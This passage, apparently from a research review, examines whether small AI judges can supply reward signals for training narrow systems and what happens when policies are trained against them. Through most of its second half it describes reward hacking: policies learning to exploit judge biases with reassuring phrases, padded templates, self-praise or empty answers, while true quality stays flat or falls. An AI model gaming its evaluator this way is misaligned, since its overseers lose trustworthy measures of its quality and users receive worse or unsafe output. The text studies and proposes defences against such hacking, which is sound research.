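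Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, found a clearer limit on how small a prompted judge can be. Both work at Composo AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject. They used RewardBench 2, a test in which a judge rates four answers from 1 to 10 and must give the correct one the highest score. GPT-5.4 did so 71.7% of the time with one rating per answer and 81.5% with the average of eight. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini also reached 81.5% with eight ratings and a sentence added to the prompt about what mattered in that kind of question. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the three, reached 71.4% with eight ratings alone, well short of mini's 79.2% under the same conditions.

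Part of the gain from averaging came from the scoring rules, which counted a tie for first place as a mistake. GPT-5.4 produced such ties on about 20% of questions with a single rating, and on 4.5% with the average of eight. Averaging therefore helps reveal a judge's slight preferences, but it cannot supply knowledge that nano lacks.

A judge of computer-use agents, for example, has nothing reliable to compare an output with. Suppose an agent has to change a setting and save a file, but it clicks the wrong button and mistakenly reports that it saved the file. A judge reading the record has to work out what the software really did, which takes much the same understanding as doing the task.

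All 27 judges that Sun and colleagues tested erred most often by accepting an unfinished task as complete, and these mistakes made up two-thirds of all errors. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. When the researchers removed the written record of the agent's thoughts and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average, whereas changing which screenshots the judges saw moved it by less than half a point.

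On the hard cases, the average judge was right 52% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best at 69.7%, but a judge that rejected every run would have scored about the same, because 70% of the runs were failures. Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model, caught only 1.5% of the failures. More reasoning helped the weaker judges by a few points and the best ones hardly at all. Trained human annotators had disagreed about most of the hard cases, so even a capable general model is a poor substitute for careful review on them.

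A program that opened the file afterwards would verify the result more cheaply than any of these judges. But someone has to write a program for each task, and it works only while the software environment still exists.

In the clinic, a weak judge with a rubric can check whether a draft includes a question about kidney problems. But if a patient takes an unusual combination of medicines that no rubric covers, the judge needs its own knowledge of how they interact.

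### A probe inside a small model

The weak judges described so far only answered a prompt. Developers can make a weak model a better judge by training it for one kind of judgement. Xie and colleagues did this with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input.

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. Xie and colleagues gave the model a question, an answer and one criterion, and took the list from the last token. They then trained a simple formula to turn those numbers into the probability that the answer met the criterion:

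$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers, *w* contains a weight for each one, and *b* is a constant. Training used GPT-4o's verdicts as the correct answers and adjusted only *w* and *b*, not the language model.

On the test questions, the probe matched GPT-4o's verdicts far better than Qwen3-1.7B's own written verdicts did, with a macro-F1 of 0.835 compared with 0.443. The small model's internal state evidently contained information about whether an answer met a criterion, but its replies did not reflect that information.

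Xie and colleagues then used the judges to train policies from Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science questions, changing only the judge between runs. GPT-4o scored the trained policies on 100 other questions. The table compares those scores with each type of judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Score of the policy it trained |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 |
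| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The best policy was trained with feedback from the 1.7B probe, a judge less than half the policy's size. This supports the idea that judging an output can be easier than producing it, although much of the knowledge again came from the rubrics.

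The ranking of the judges is less certain. The policy scores have margins of error of about ±0.07, and Xie and colleagues trained each policy only once. The comparison also favours the probes, because GPT-4o both labelled their training data and scored the policies, while the 8B model that wrote its verdicts was not trained on GPT-4o's labels. A blind review by a member of the research team confirms part of the result. The reviewer preferred the 1.7B probe's policy to the untrained model in 72 of 100 cases, and the untrained model in six. But the review did not compare the probe's policy with the 8B judge's.

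The 8B probe was the most accurate judge on fixed answers but trained the worst policy. Late in training it gave nearly full marks to every sampled rollout, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. Choosing a judge by accuracy alone would have meant choosing the wrong one, just as Lee and colleagues' accuracy scores for reward models favored the worse prompt.

The size of the training set may be the most useful number for assessing premise 3. The probes used in reinforcement learning needed only 3,766 verdicts from GPT-4o, on 500 answers, which cost about $2.43. A nurse spending 30 seconds on each verdict could supply as many in about 31 hours, which would cost the clinic about $1,900. Nobody has reported trying this, and nurses' verdicts would be noisier than GPT-4o's. Still, the method needs so few labels that it gives little support to the claim that only a capable model could have supplied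 them.

The probe transferred only partly to new subjects. A probe trained on science rubrics had a macro-F1 of 0.718 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medicine. A developer with a hundred tasks would therefore need new labels for many of them.

### Small models trained on a larger model's verdicts

Developers can also train an entire small model on a larger model's verdicts. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) does this for step-by-step instructions. Its judge reads a goal, a reference procedure and the steps a policy model wrote, and decides whether the steps contain a mistake serious enough to prevent the goal. For example, when the goal was to sell a share in a jointly owned flat, the policy model left out a legally required 30-day wait.

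Researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPT-5's verdicts on 73,000 outputs. The resulting judge, How2Judge, agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time. On 200 examples with human labels, it agreed with the majority of three annotators 80.5% of the time, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5. The difference is five examples, too few to show that GPT-5 is better. Individual annotators agreed with the others 85% to 88% of the time, so both models were slightly worse than a person.

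How2Judge, together with programs that checked format and length, also provided the reward for training three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The share of their procedures without a serious mistake rose by 10 to 13 percentage points, and the gains persisted when GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the judges.

The project allows a rough comparison between writing procedures and judging them with models of the same size. Before this training, an 8B Qwen model wrote procedures without a serious mistake 38.5% of the time. How2Judge, also an 8B Qwen model, agreed with the human majority about 80% of the time when it judged procedures. The percentages measure different things, and a judge that guessed would agree about half the time. The judge was also trained on its task and given a reference procedure, while the writer had neither. The gap therefore shows how much a small judge can do with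 training and a reference.

How2Judge covers 14 topics, from cookery to law, so one small judge can serve many narrow systems if they all need the same kind of judgement. But the 200 human-labelled examples excluded procedures that require specialist knowledge, and the judge's accuracy on those procedures is unknown.

Sun and colleagues tried the same approach on the harder problem of judging computer use. They had several strong models judge a large collection of agent records and kept only the records with nearly unanimous verdicts. This left 96,600 training examples, each with a judge's written reasoning. They produced OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B by fine-tuning two Qwen3.5 models on these examples, then giving them further reinforcement learning focused on runs that look successful but are not.

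In the table below, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successful runs that a judge accepts and the share of failed runs that it rejects. A judge that rejected everything would score 50%.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, all cases | Balanced accuracy, hard cases | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 79.4% | 55.9% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.3% | 61.9% | 57.6% |
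| Qwen3.5-35B, before training | 83.5% | 60.3% | 36.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 64.3% | 60.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

Training closed most of the gap between the 9B model and Claude Opus 4.8 across all cases, but less than half of the gap on hard cases. After training, the 9B model caught four times as many hard failures, but the share of hard successes it accepted fell from 97.7% to 66.3%. Sun and colleagues estimate that the 9B model costs 30 to 60 times less to run than the strongest judges.

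The method of choosing labels may have limited what the small judges could learn. Keeping only the records on which strong models agreed removes many wrong labels, but it also removes the ambiguous records that most resemble the hard cases. If all the strong models mistake the same convincing failure for a success, the wrong label stays in. The larger OS-Shepherd did only slightly better than the smaller one on hard cases, so using a larger student model alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

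### Judges written as programs

A capable model can also write the judge as a program, which then runs without the model. For PAJAMA, the system described in *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short programs that each score a reply on one aspect of quality, such as whether it stays on topic or breaks off early. The researchers tested the programs on 500 comparisons with known answers and kept fewer than 20 for each dataset. Each program votes for one of two replies, or abstains if their scores are close, and a statistical model gives more weight to the programs it estimates to be more reliable.

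Across five datasets, the programs chose the right reply 78.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. They did about as well as OLMo-2-13B and ran 47 times faster. Sending their low-confidence cases to OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, raised accuracy to 82.2%. This combination needed no capable model after Claude had written the programs.

Huang and colleagues also used the programs to label 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, at about a fiftieth of the cost of GPT-4's labels. They trained some reward models on the programs' labels and others on GPT-4's. On test questions from the same datasets, the reward models trained on the programs' labels were 92.2% accurate on one dataset and 82.8% on the other, compared with 97.2% and 90.2% for those trained on GPT-4's labels.

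On RewardBench, a separate test, the programs' reward models averaged 55.8% and 61.6%, against 52.2% and 57.5% for GPT-4's. But guessing would score about 50%, so these reward models are all weak, and the result does not show that the programs are better judges than GPT-4.

People can read a program and correct it directly, which they cannot do with a language model. When Huang and colleagues found that their program favoured heavily formatted replies, a coding agent removed the extra points for lists and headings. Adding formatting then changed the verdict in 14% of comparisons, down from 23%. But the heavily formatted reply won slightly more often than before, so a readable program still needs testing after each change.

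These programs judge text by features such as length, vocabulary and structure. For the clinic, a program could look for the word "kidney" in a draft, but it would have trouble telling "Do you have any kidney problems?" from "Your kidneys will be fine". Telling them apart would need a language model.

Robots and games are better suited to reward programs, because a simulator can provide a robot's exact position or a player's score. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward code for 29 simulated tasks, most of them involving robots. GPT-4 proposed several reward functions, the researchers trained a policy on each, and GPT-4 used the results to write better ones. The final code did better than rewards written by human experts on 83% of the tasks. GPT-4 did not judge any of the robots' movements, so it was needed only while the reward code was being written.

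*Eureka* needed a separate measure of success for each task to tell which reward function had worked. A simulator can measure how far a robot has walked, but many tasks have no such measure. In *REvolve* (2025), Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues instead asked people which of the resulting behaviours looked better, including in simulated driving, where good behaviour is hard to define. The language model still wrote the code, and human feedback determined which code to keep. The clinic might do something similar for its simpler checks, with a model writing scoring programs and nurses discarding the bad ones.

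### Where the small judges come from

A critic can point out that nearly all these judges were built using a capable general model. GPT-4o labelled the probes' training data, GPT-5 trained How2Judge, a group of strong models trained OS-Shepherd, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the programs. GPT-4.1 also extracted the reference procedures for *How2Everything* from web pages, which took 252,000 requests. The small judges may therefore be a cheaper way to get a large model's judgement.

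The usual reply is that developers use the capable model once and can then do without it, which is correct for continuous judging. Chang and colleagues could train any number of policies against How2Judge without calling GPT-5 again. A clinic running a similar judge on its own computer would be unaffected if the company behind the large model raised its prices or closed.

But new labels are usually needed for each kind of judgement, and again whenever the task or the policy's outputs change enough. The 1.7B probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when it judged answers from two unfamiliar models. A capable model is the cheapest way to relabel the outputs.

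A judge's history doesn't show that a capable model was necessary either. That depends on whether people could have done the same work. A nurse could replace GPT-4o in the probe experiment for about $1,900. Replacing GPT-5 in *How2Everything* would have been much harder. Chang and colleagues paid three people $3,600 to label 200 examples each, or $6 per label, so even one human label for each of the 73,000 outputs would have cost about $438,000.

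Most developers could not have people label all of OS-Shepherd's 96,600 examples. The examples come from at least 48,300 records, and Sun and colleagues' human labels took 47 minutes per record, so labeling them all would take about 38,000 hours. Fewer, carefully chosen labels might be enough, as they were for the probe, but the study did not test this.

### The premise that survives

Premise 3 is too strong as originally stated, because at least some tasks don't need a capable general model to judge continuously. Small judges were enough to train useful policies for science questions and everyday instructions, and a very small labeller was enough for summaries in Lee and colleagues' experiments. In the science and instruction experiments, the judge had a rubric or a reference procedure to check the output against. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped their smallest judge most,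 which fits this pattern.

A weaker version of the claim is true. Without an automatic score, the cheapest way to get good feedback is usually to have a capable general model label a batch of outputs, or write the rubric or program, for each new kind of judgement. People can do this instead when a few thousand quick labels or a short rubric is enough. When a task needs tens of thousands of slow or expert judgements, most developers cannot afford to replace the model with people, so the phrase "only by relying on" is accurate.

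Some tasks also need a capable judge during training, because the judge must supply missing knowledge or work out what really happened. Small judges are still clearly worse at this, and on the hardest computer-use cases the best general models are unreliable too.

The clinic falls between these cases. Its nurses could write and check rubrics for common questions, and a small model would then apply them as the judge. The clinic would still need a capable model or a nurse to judge a draft about an unusual combination of medicines.

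## What happens to a judge's errors when a system is trained against it

Most of the accuracy figures for small judges come from fixed sets of outputs, but during training a policy's outputs change in whatever direction raises the score. If the judge wrongly accepts some kind of output, the policy learns to produce more of it. Yu and colleagues point out that a judge's mistakes only add noise when it grades a fixed set of answers, while in training any consistent mistake becomes an incentive. Premise 2 therefore needs AI feedback that stays good while a policy is trained against it.

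### How a score rises while quality stays flat

Suppose 60% of the clinic's drafts are safe to send and 40% are not. The judge gives safe drafts 1 and unsafe ones 0, except that it also gives 1 to unsafe drafts containing a reassuring phrase, such as "this is fine for most people". At first only one unsafe draft in ten contains the phrase, so the judge is wrong about 4% of all drafts, and a test on those drafts would show 96% accuracy.

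On a hard question, the policy might write four unsafe drafts, one of which contains the phrase. The judge gives that draft 1 and the others 0, so GRPO makes the reassuring draft more likely. As this repeats on other hard questions, the share of unsafe drafts containing the phrase eventually reaches nine in ten, without the policy learning any medicine. The judge now accepts 96% of drafts, up from 64%, but only 60% are safe, as before. Its accuracy has fallen from 96% to 64%, although the judge has not changed.

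Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

In the clinic, the average score rises from 0.64 to 0.96. The noise averages out, as it does with nurses' labels, and the whole increase comes from bias, which grows from 0.04 to 0.36 while true quality stays at 0.60. Wang, Hao and colleagues define reward hacking as this pattern, in which the bias term grows while true quality stays flat or falls.

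Random errors do much less harm. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a share *a* of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share *b* of good ones, with no pattern to either. A good answer then earns 1 − *b* on average and a bad one earns *a*, so the difference that drives learning is

$$(1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

If a judge marks 10% of right answers wrong and 10% of wrong answers right, the average reward for a right answer is 0.8 higher than for a wrong one, instead of 1, and the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, found that experiments broadly agree with this. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still reached 72.0% on the test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed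 when only 30% were reversed.

A judge's errors do more damage when a policy can learn to trigger them. In a study of arithmetic tasks, a policy trained with a checker that also accepted any answer containing the word "python" ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Language-model judges have such triggers without anyone planting them. Five of ten training runs against one judge of mathematics answers collapsed, and most of the outputs it wrongly accepted were empty.

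### School mathematics against a frozen judge

Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a kind of hacking that is harder to spot than empty answers. He trained two small Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a judge that did not change during training. The judge was given the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was right. Wang had the correct answers, so he could check the judge's scores against them.

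The table gives results for the smaller policy. *Discrimination*, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The wrong answers in the third column come from training. The last two columns come from 200 problems kept for testing.

| Judge | Discrimination | Wrong answers accepted | Test answers accepted | Test answers correct |
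|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Under the 3B judge, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With the 7B Qwen judge, accuracy did not fall, but the policy still learned nothing measurable. The larger policy did not improve under that judge either, staying at 61%.

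The mistakes that the 7B judge accepted looked like ordinary work. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the solution. A nurse skimming fluent drafts might miss a similar error in a dose.

Watching the accuracy of the training rollouts would not have helped either, because it rose from 24% to 39% under the 3B judge. Rollouts are random samples, and a further check suggested that the policy was mostly sampling its most likely answers more often. When it gave its single most likely answer to each test problem, it was no more accurate than before.

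Wang measured the depth of hacking as the share of initially rejected kinds of wrong answer that the judge later accepted, or more exactly (late rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate). Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, depth fell as the judge's discrimination rose, with a rank correlation of −0.69, though the margin of error is wide (−0.94 to −0.14). Judge size predicted depth poorly across model families. For the smaller policy, depth was 0.37 with the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 with the 8B Llama and 0.85 with the 7B OLMo.

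Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward to test whether the judges had caused the lack of progress. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so its judges had limited its progress. The smaller policy's gain of 2.2 points could have been due to chance, so it may have been unable to learn much from such short training. Its losses with the judges can still be attributed to them, since no such fall occurred when the correct answers were the reward.

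This is one author's study of small models, with two to four runs per pairing, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code and the manuscript under his direction. The judges answered without reasoning first, and training left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which probably made hacking easier. School mathematics doesn't need a judge, because a program can check the answers, but those checks make the experiment useful because they reveal the judge's errors. In fields such as medicine, the truth is much harder to establish.

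### A stronger judge as a second opinion

When no program can check the answers, researchers have used a stronger judge to check the judge that gives the rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on RubricHub's medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini applied the rubrics in some runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI, applied them in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect the training.

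At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

On medical answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%, a difference a developer might well accept to save money. But by the end of training, about two-thirds of the policy's new gains under GPT-4o-mini were false credit, compared with about a fifth under GPT-OSS-120B.

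HealthBench scores confirm that the policy itself got worse. The version trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The version trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended, at 0.316.

False credit may also have inflated Gunjal and colleagues' results, since they also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their comparison of model-written rubrics with physicians' rubrics is probably less affected, because both policies had the same judge.

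The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed an answer had said something it hadn't, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. In the clinic, a judge might decide that "your doctor may want to monitor your kidneys" counts as asking about kidney problems. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria should reduce the errors on partial answers, though RubricHub's writers already had instructions to test one thing at a time.

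In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the same divergence in a separate set of runs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, graded the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. In medicine, both judges' scores rose until about step 240. Claude's then fell from its peak of 31%, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In science, Claude's score dropped about 22 points from its peak. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

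A constant gap between two judges' scores is weak evidence that a system is exploiting the first judge's errors, because the second judge may just be stricter. If one judge's scores rise while the other's fall, the evidence is stronger. But even a stronger model can share blind spots with the judge it checks. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models together provide only about as much evidence as two independent votes, so unanimity among three models is weaker evidence than three independent votes would be.

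### When the rubric is the problem

A better judge cannot make up for a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare answers from the original model with answers from the medical policy trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something and only 9% covered correctness or things to avoid. A policy can earn most of the points by adding material, and the longer answers also contained more false claims. The researchers did not change the rubrics to test this explanation.

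A draft could satisfy every line of the nurses' rubric and still include dangerous advice that no line mentions, which is a worse problem for the clinic than a lenient judge. Adding penalties, the obvious fix, backfired in RubricHub's experiments. A safer check is for nurses to choose, without the rubric, which of two drafts they would rather send.

### Planting a bias to see what happens

Natural judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore added known biases deliberately. One Qwen judge scored each answer against its rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. Because the researchers recorded the bonus separately, they could see when the policy began to exploit it.

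Hacking appeared in six of eight runs, which tested four features on each of two datasets. On health questions, training without a bonus raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but with a bonus for self-praise the score fell to 36.1.

Hacking began as early as step 68 in one run and as late as step 478 in another. It tended to begin sooner when the exploited feature already appeared in good answers. In the earliest case, the feature was about equally common in good and bad answers, while in the latest, its odds of appearing in a good answer were about half its odds of appearing in a bad one. Good replies to patients are often reassuring, so if the clinic's judge overrates reassurance, hacking would probably begin early in training.

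The researchers also built an agent to look for hacking in the training logs. It had access to the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often the shortcut appeared and narrowed down when it began. The best version flagged all six hacked runs, and its estimate of when the hacking started was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six, because a late answer can look normal on its own.

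These results don't give a false-alarm rate, since hacking occurred in every test run. Each run also had a single planted bias, which is probably easier to find than a natural mixture of biases. The agent only raises an alarm, so someone still has to repair the judge or stop the training.

### Stopping, dropping and escalating

Stopping training early is the simplest remedy, provided the developer knows when to stop. The training judge can't show when, because its score keeps rising. A stronger judge can find the point where quality peaks, as it did for Mahmoud's and Yang's teams, but the developer has to pay to run it at every check.

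Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the policy itself. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. That probability rises as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. Under the weak judge, it stopped rising partway through training, and in all four main runs its peak came within 100 steps of the panel's. Under the strong judge, it rose until the end of training, even though judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the original model. The signal therefore does not detect a faulty rubric.

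Rubric dropout is meant to make hacking harder. At every step the training program ignores a random selection of a question's criteria, often about half, and scores all the drafts for that question on the remaining ones. A template that satisfies "well organised" then raises the score only when that criterion is kept. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the 8B policy, with the late score averaged over steps 400 to 600.

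| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late scores by up to 7 points but did not stop the decline. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have preserved 17 points, more than twice what dropout gained. Those peak scores are somewhat inflated, because the peaks were chosen afterwards using the same test questions. Dropout adds no expense and works alongside early stopping, so developers have little reason not to try it. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together improved the results further, because otherwise a remaining duplicate would keep rewarding the same trick.

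Another approach is to use an expensive judge only for difficult cases. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that compares two outputs and estimates how unfamiliar the pair is. They send unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The estimate is meant to separate pairs unlike the training data, where a better judge can help, from close calls on which people disagree.

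On RM-Bench, a test full of misleading differences in style, the reward model alone was right 68.0% of the time. Sending the most unfamiliar 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs gave 77.1%, and sending every pair gave 88.1%. The benefit for trained policies was smaller. When about 18% of comparisons went to DeepSeek-R1, the policy's win rate on a benchmark of open-ended requests was 29.8%, compared with 28.1% for the reward model alone and 28.5% for random selection.

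Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this reduces hacking. It can only help with errors that the reward model makes with low confidence, and a model that has learned to reward reassuring phrases may score them with high confidence. In Hakimi and colleagues' work, for instance, classifiers' mistakes were more often confident after training on AI labels than after training on human ones.

Developers can also limit what the judge sees. Yu and colleagues, who trained a model to answer questions about images, hid the images from the judge because it might otherwise work out a fact from an image and credit an answer that never mentioned it. They hid the correct values from the model that extracts values from answers for a similar reason. Their audits found fewer wrongly credited answers as a result. The clinic could hide a patient's chart from its judge when the criterion is whether the draft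 asks about kidney problems.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. With ordinary AI feedback, the policy soon learned to exploit the judge. When a critic argued against each answer before the judge decided, the judge remained reliable throughout training and the policy reached a higher peak accuracy. Weakening the judge further sped up the hacking, but an extra round of debate offset this. The method adds the cost of a critic capable enough to find the policy's mistakes.

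Fresh human labels are the oldest remedy. They date back to the Atari experiments, in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model learned unintended behavior. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain cases to people but did not test this. No recent study appears to have measured how much regular human checks reduce the hacking of a language-model judge, so the evidence for them comes from older work with reward models.

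### How good the judge must be, and how often people must check it

The evidence mostly suggests that a small judge is not enough for a small, narrow system, because smaller policies are no less able to exploit a judge's weaknesses. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of false credit began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as it had with 7 billion. Haosen Wang's smaller policy fooled a 3B judge about three and a half times sooner than his larger policy fooled a 7B one, even though the 3B judge was larger relative to its policy. He tested too few pairings to settle the question, and a policy far more capable than its judge may well behave differently.

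The clinic should therefore choose a judge by its errors on the drafts that training produces. It could train the policy briefly against each candidate judge and have nurses read the highest-scoring drafts. A cheap judge that passes this test may be enough for a short run. For a longer run, the clinic needs either a better judge or an independent way to tell when to stop training.

A capable model could provide that check without scoring every rollout. Grading 1,000 answers every 20 steps for 600 steps takes 30,000 verdicts, about 2% of the 1.6 million that a large rubric run needs. This weakens premise 3 again, because occasional checks are few enough for people to do as well.

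In the example of the reassuring phrase, about 6% of the accepted drafts are unsafe at the start and 37.5% at the end. A nurse who reads 50 accepted drafts would expect to find about three unsafe ones at first and 19 later, a difference that would be hard to miss. Reading 50 drafts at three minutes each costs $150.

The studies don't support any fixed schedule, since hacking began after a few dozen steps in some runs and several hundred in others. The clinic might have a nurse check every 100 steps, and sooner if a stronger judge's score stops following the training judge's. Over 600 steps, the scheduled checks would cost $900, on top of the roughly $2,100 the clinic already spends with model-supplied labels. The clinic would also have to repeat the checks whenever it retrained the policy or changed the judge or the rubric. As with the gold set, some of the 50 drafts should come from rare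 but dangerous cases.

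## Whether narrow systems keep their advantages if a general model judges them

Premise 4 of the critic's argument is that using a general model as the judge removes much of the reason for building narrow systems. Critics may be concerned about competitiveness or safety. The competitiveness complaint is that if the clinic has access to a model that can recognise a good reply, it could have that model write the replies. The safety complaint is that a policy trained on a model's judgements might pick up the model's faults, including those that made people wary of general models.

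### Whether the judge could do the task itself

A model can be a useful judge of work it does badly. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do "deep research", which means searching the web and scientific papers, then writing a long report with citations. DR Tulu is narrow in Drexler's sense because it has one task, although its reports can be about almost anything.

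Training started with Qwen3-8B, an open model, which first learned to imitate about 16,000 examples of GPT-5 searching and answering. It then went through reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions, with GPT-4.1 writing most of the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applying them. At each reinforcement learning step, GPT-4.1 compared Qwen's latest reports on a question and added criteria that rewarded new strengths or penalized new tricks, such as copying sources word for word to earn citation points. A program then dropped any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same.

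The table shows scores on four tests of long answers.

| System | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| After imitating GPT-5 | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| After reinforcement learning (DR Tulu) | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
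| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |

According to Shao and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini do deep research poorly. A developer with only those two models could therefore have used them to judge the task but not to do it well. When the weaker Qwen3-8B both wrote and applied the rubrics, the policy averaged 58.3 after 1,000 steps, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models. *ACE-RL* (2025) reports a similar result for long-form writing. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on its own checks of each question's requirements scored 81.8, while one trained on an 8-billion-parameter judge's general ratings scored 79.7.

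The comparison with GPT-5 is less favorable to narrow systems. GPT-5 matches DR Tulu's average and scored higher on three of the four tests. The exception is ScholarQA, which gives credit for precise citations. Without that test, GPT-5 leads on average by 62.8 to 58.0. Shao and colleagues also tested systems on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, written with medical experts. The systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini found more of the facts the experts wanted than DR Tulu did.

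DR Tulu also gained more from GPT-5's examples than from the judge. About two-thirds of its improvement over plain Qwen3-8B came from imitating those examples, before any judging began. Anyone who could follow this recipe in full already had access to a general model that did the task about as well, so the remaining reason to train DR Tulu was that it is cheaper to run.

### How many uses repay the training

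The training pays for itself once the savings on each use add up to its cost:

$$\text{uses needed} = \frac{\text{cost of training}}{\text{general model's cost per use} - \text{small model's cost per use}}$$

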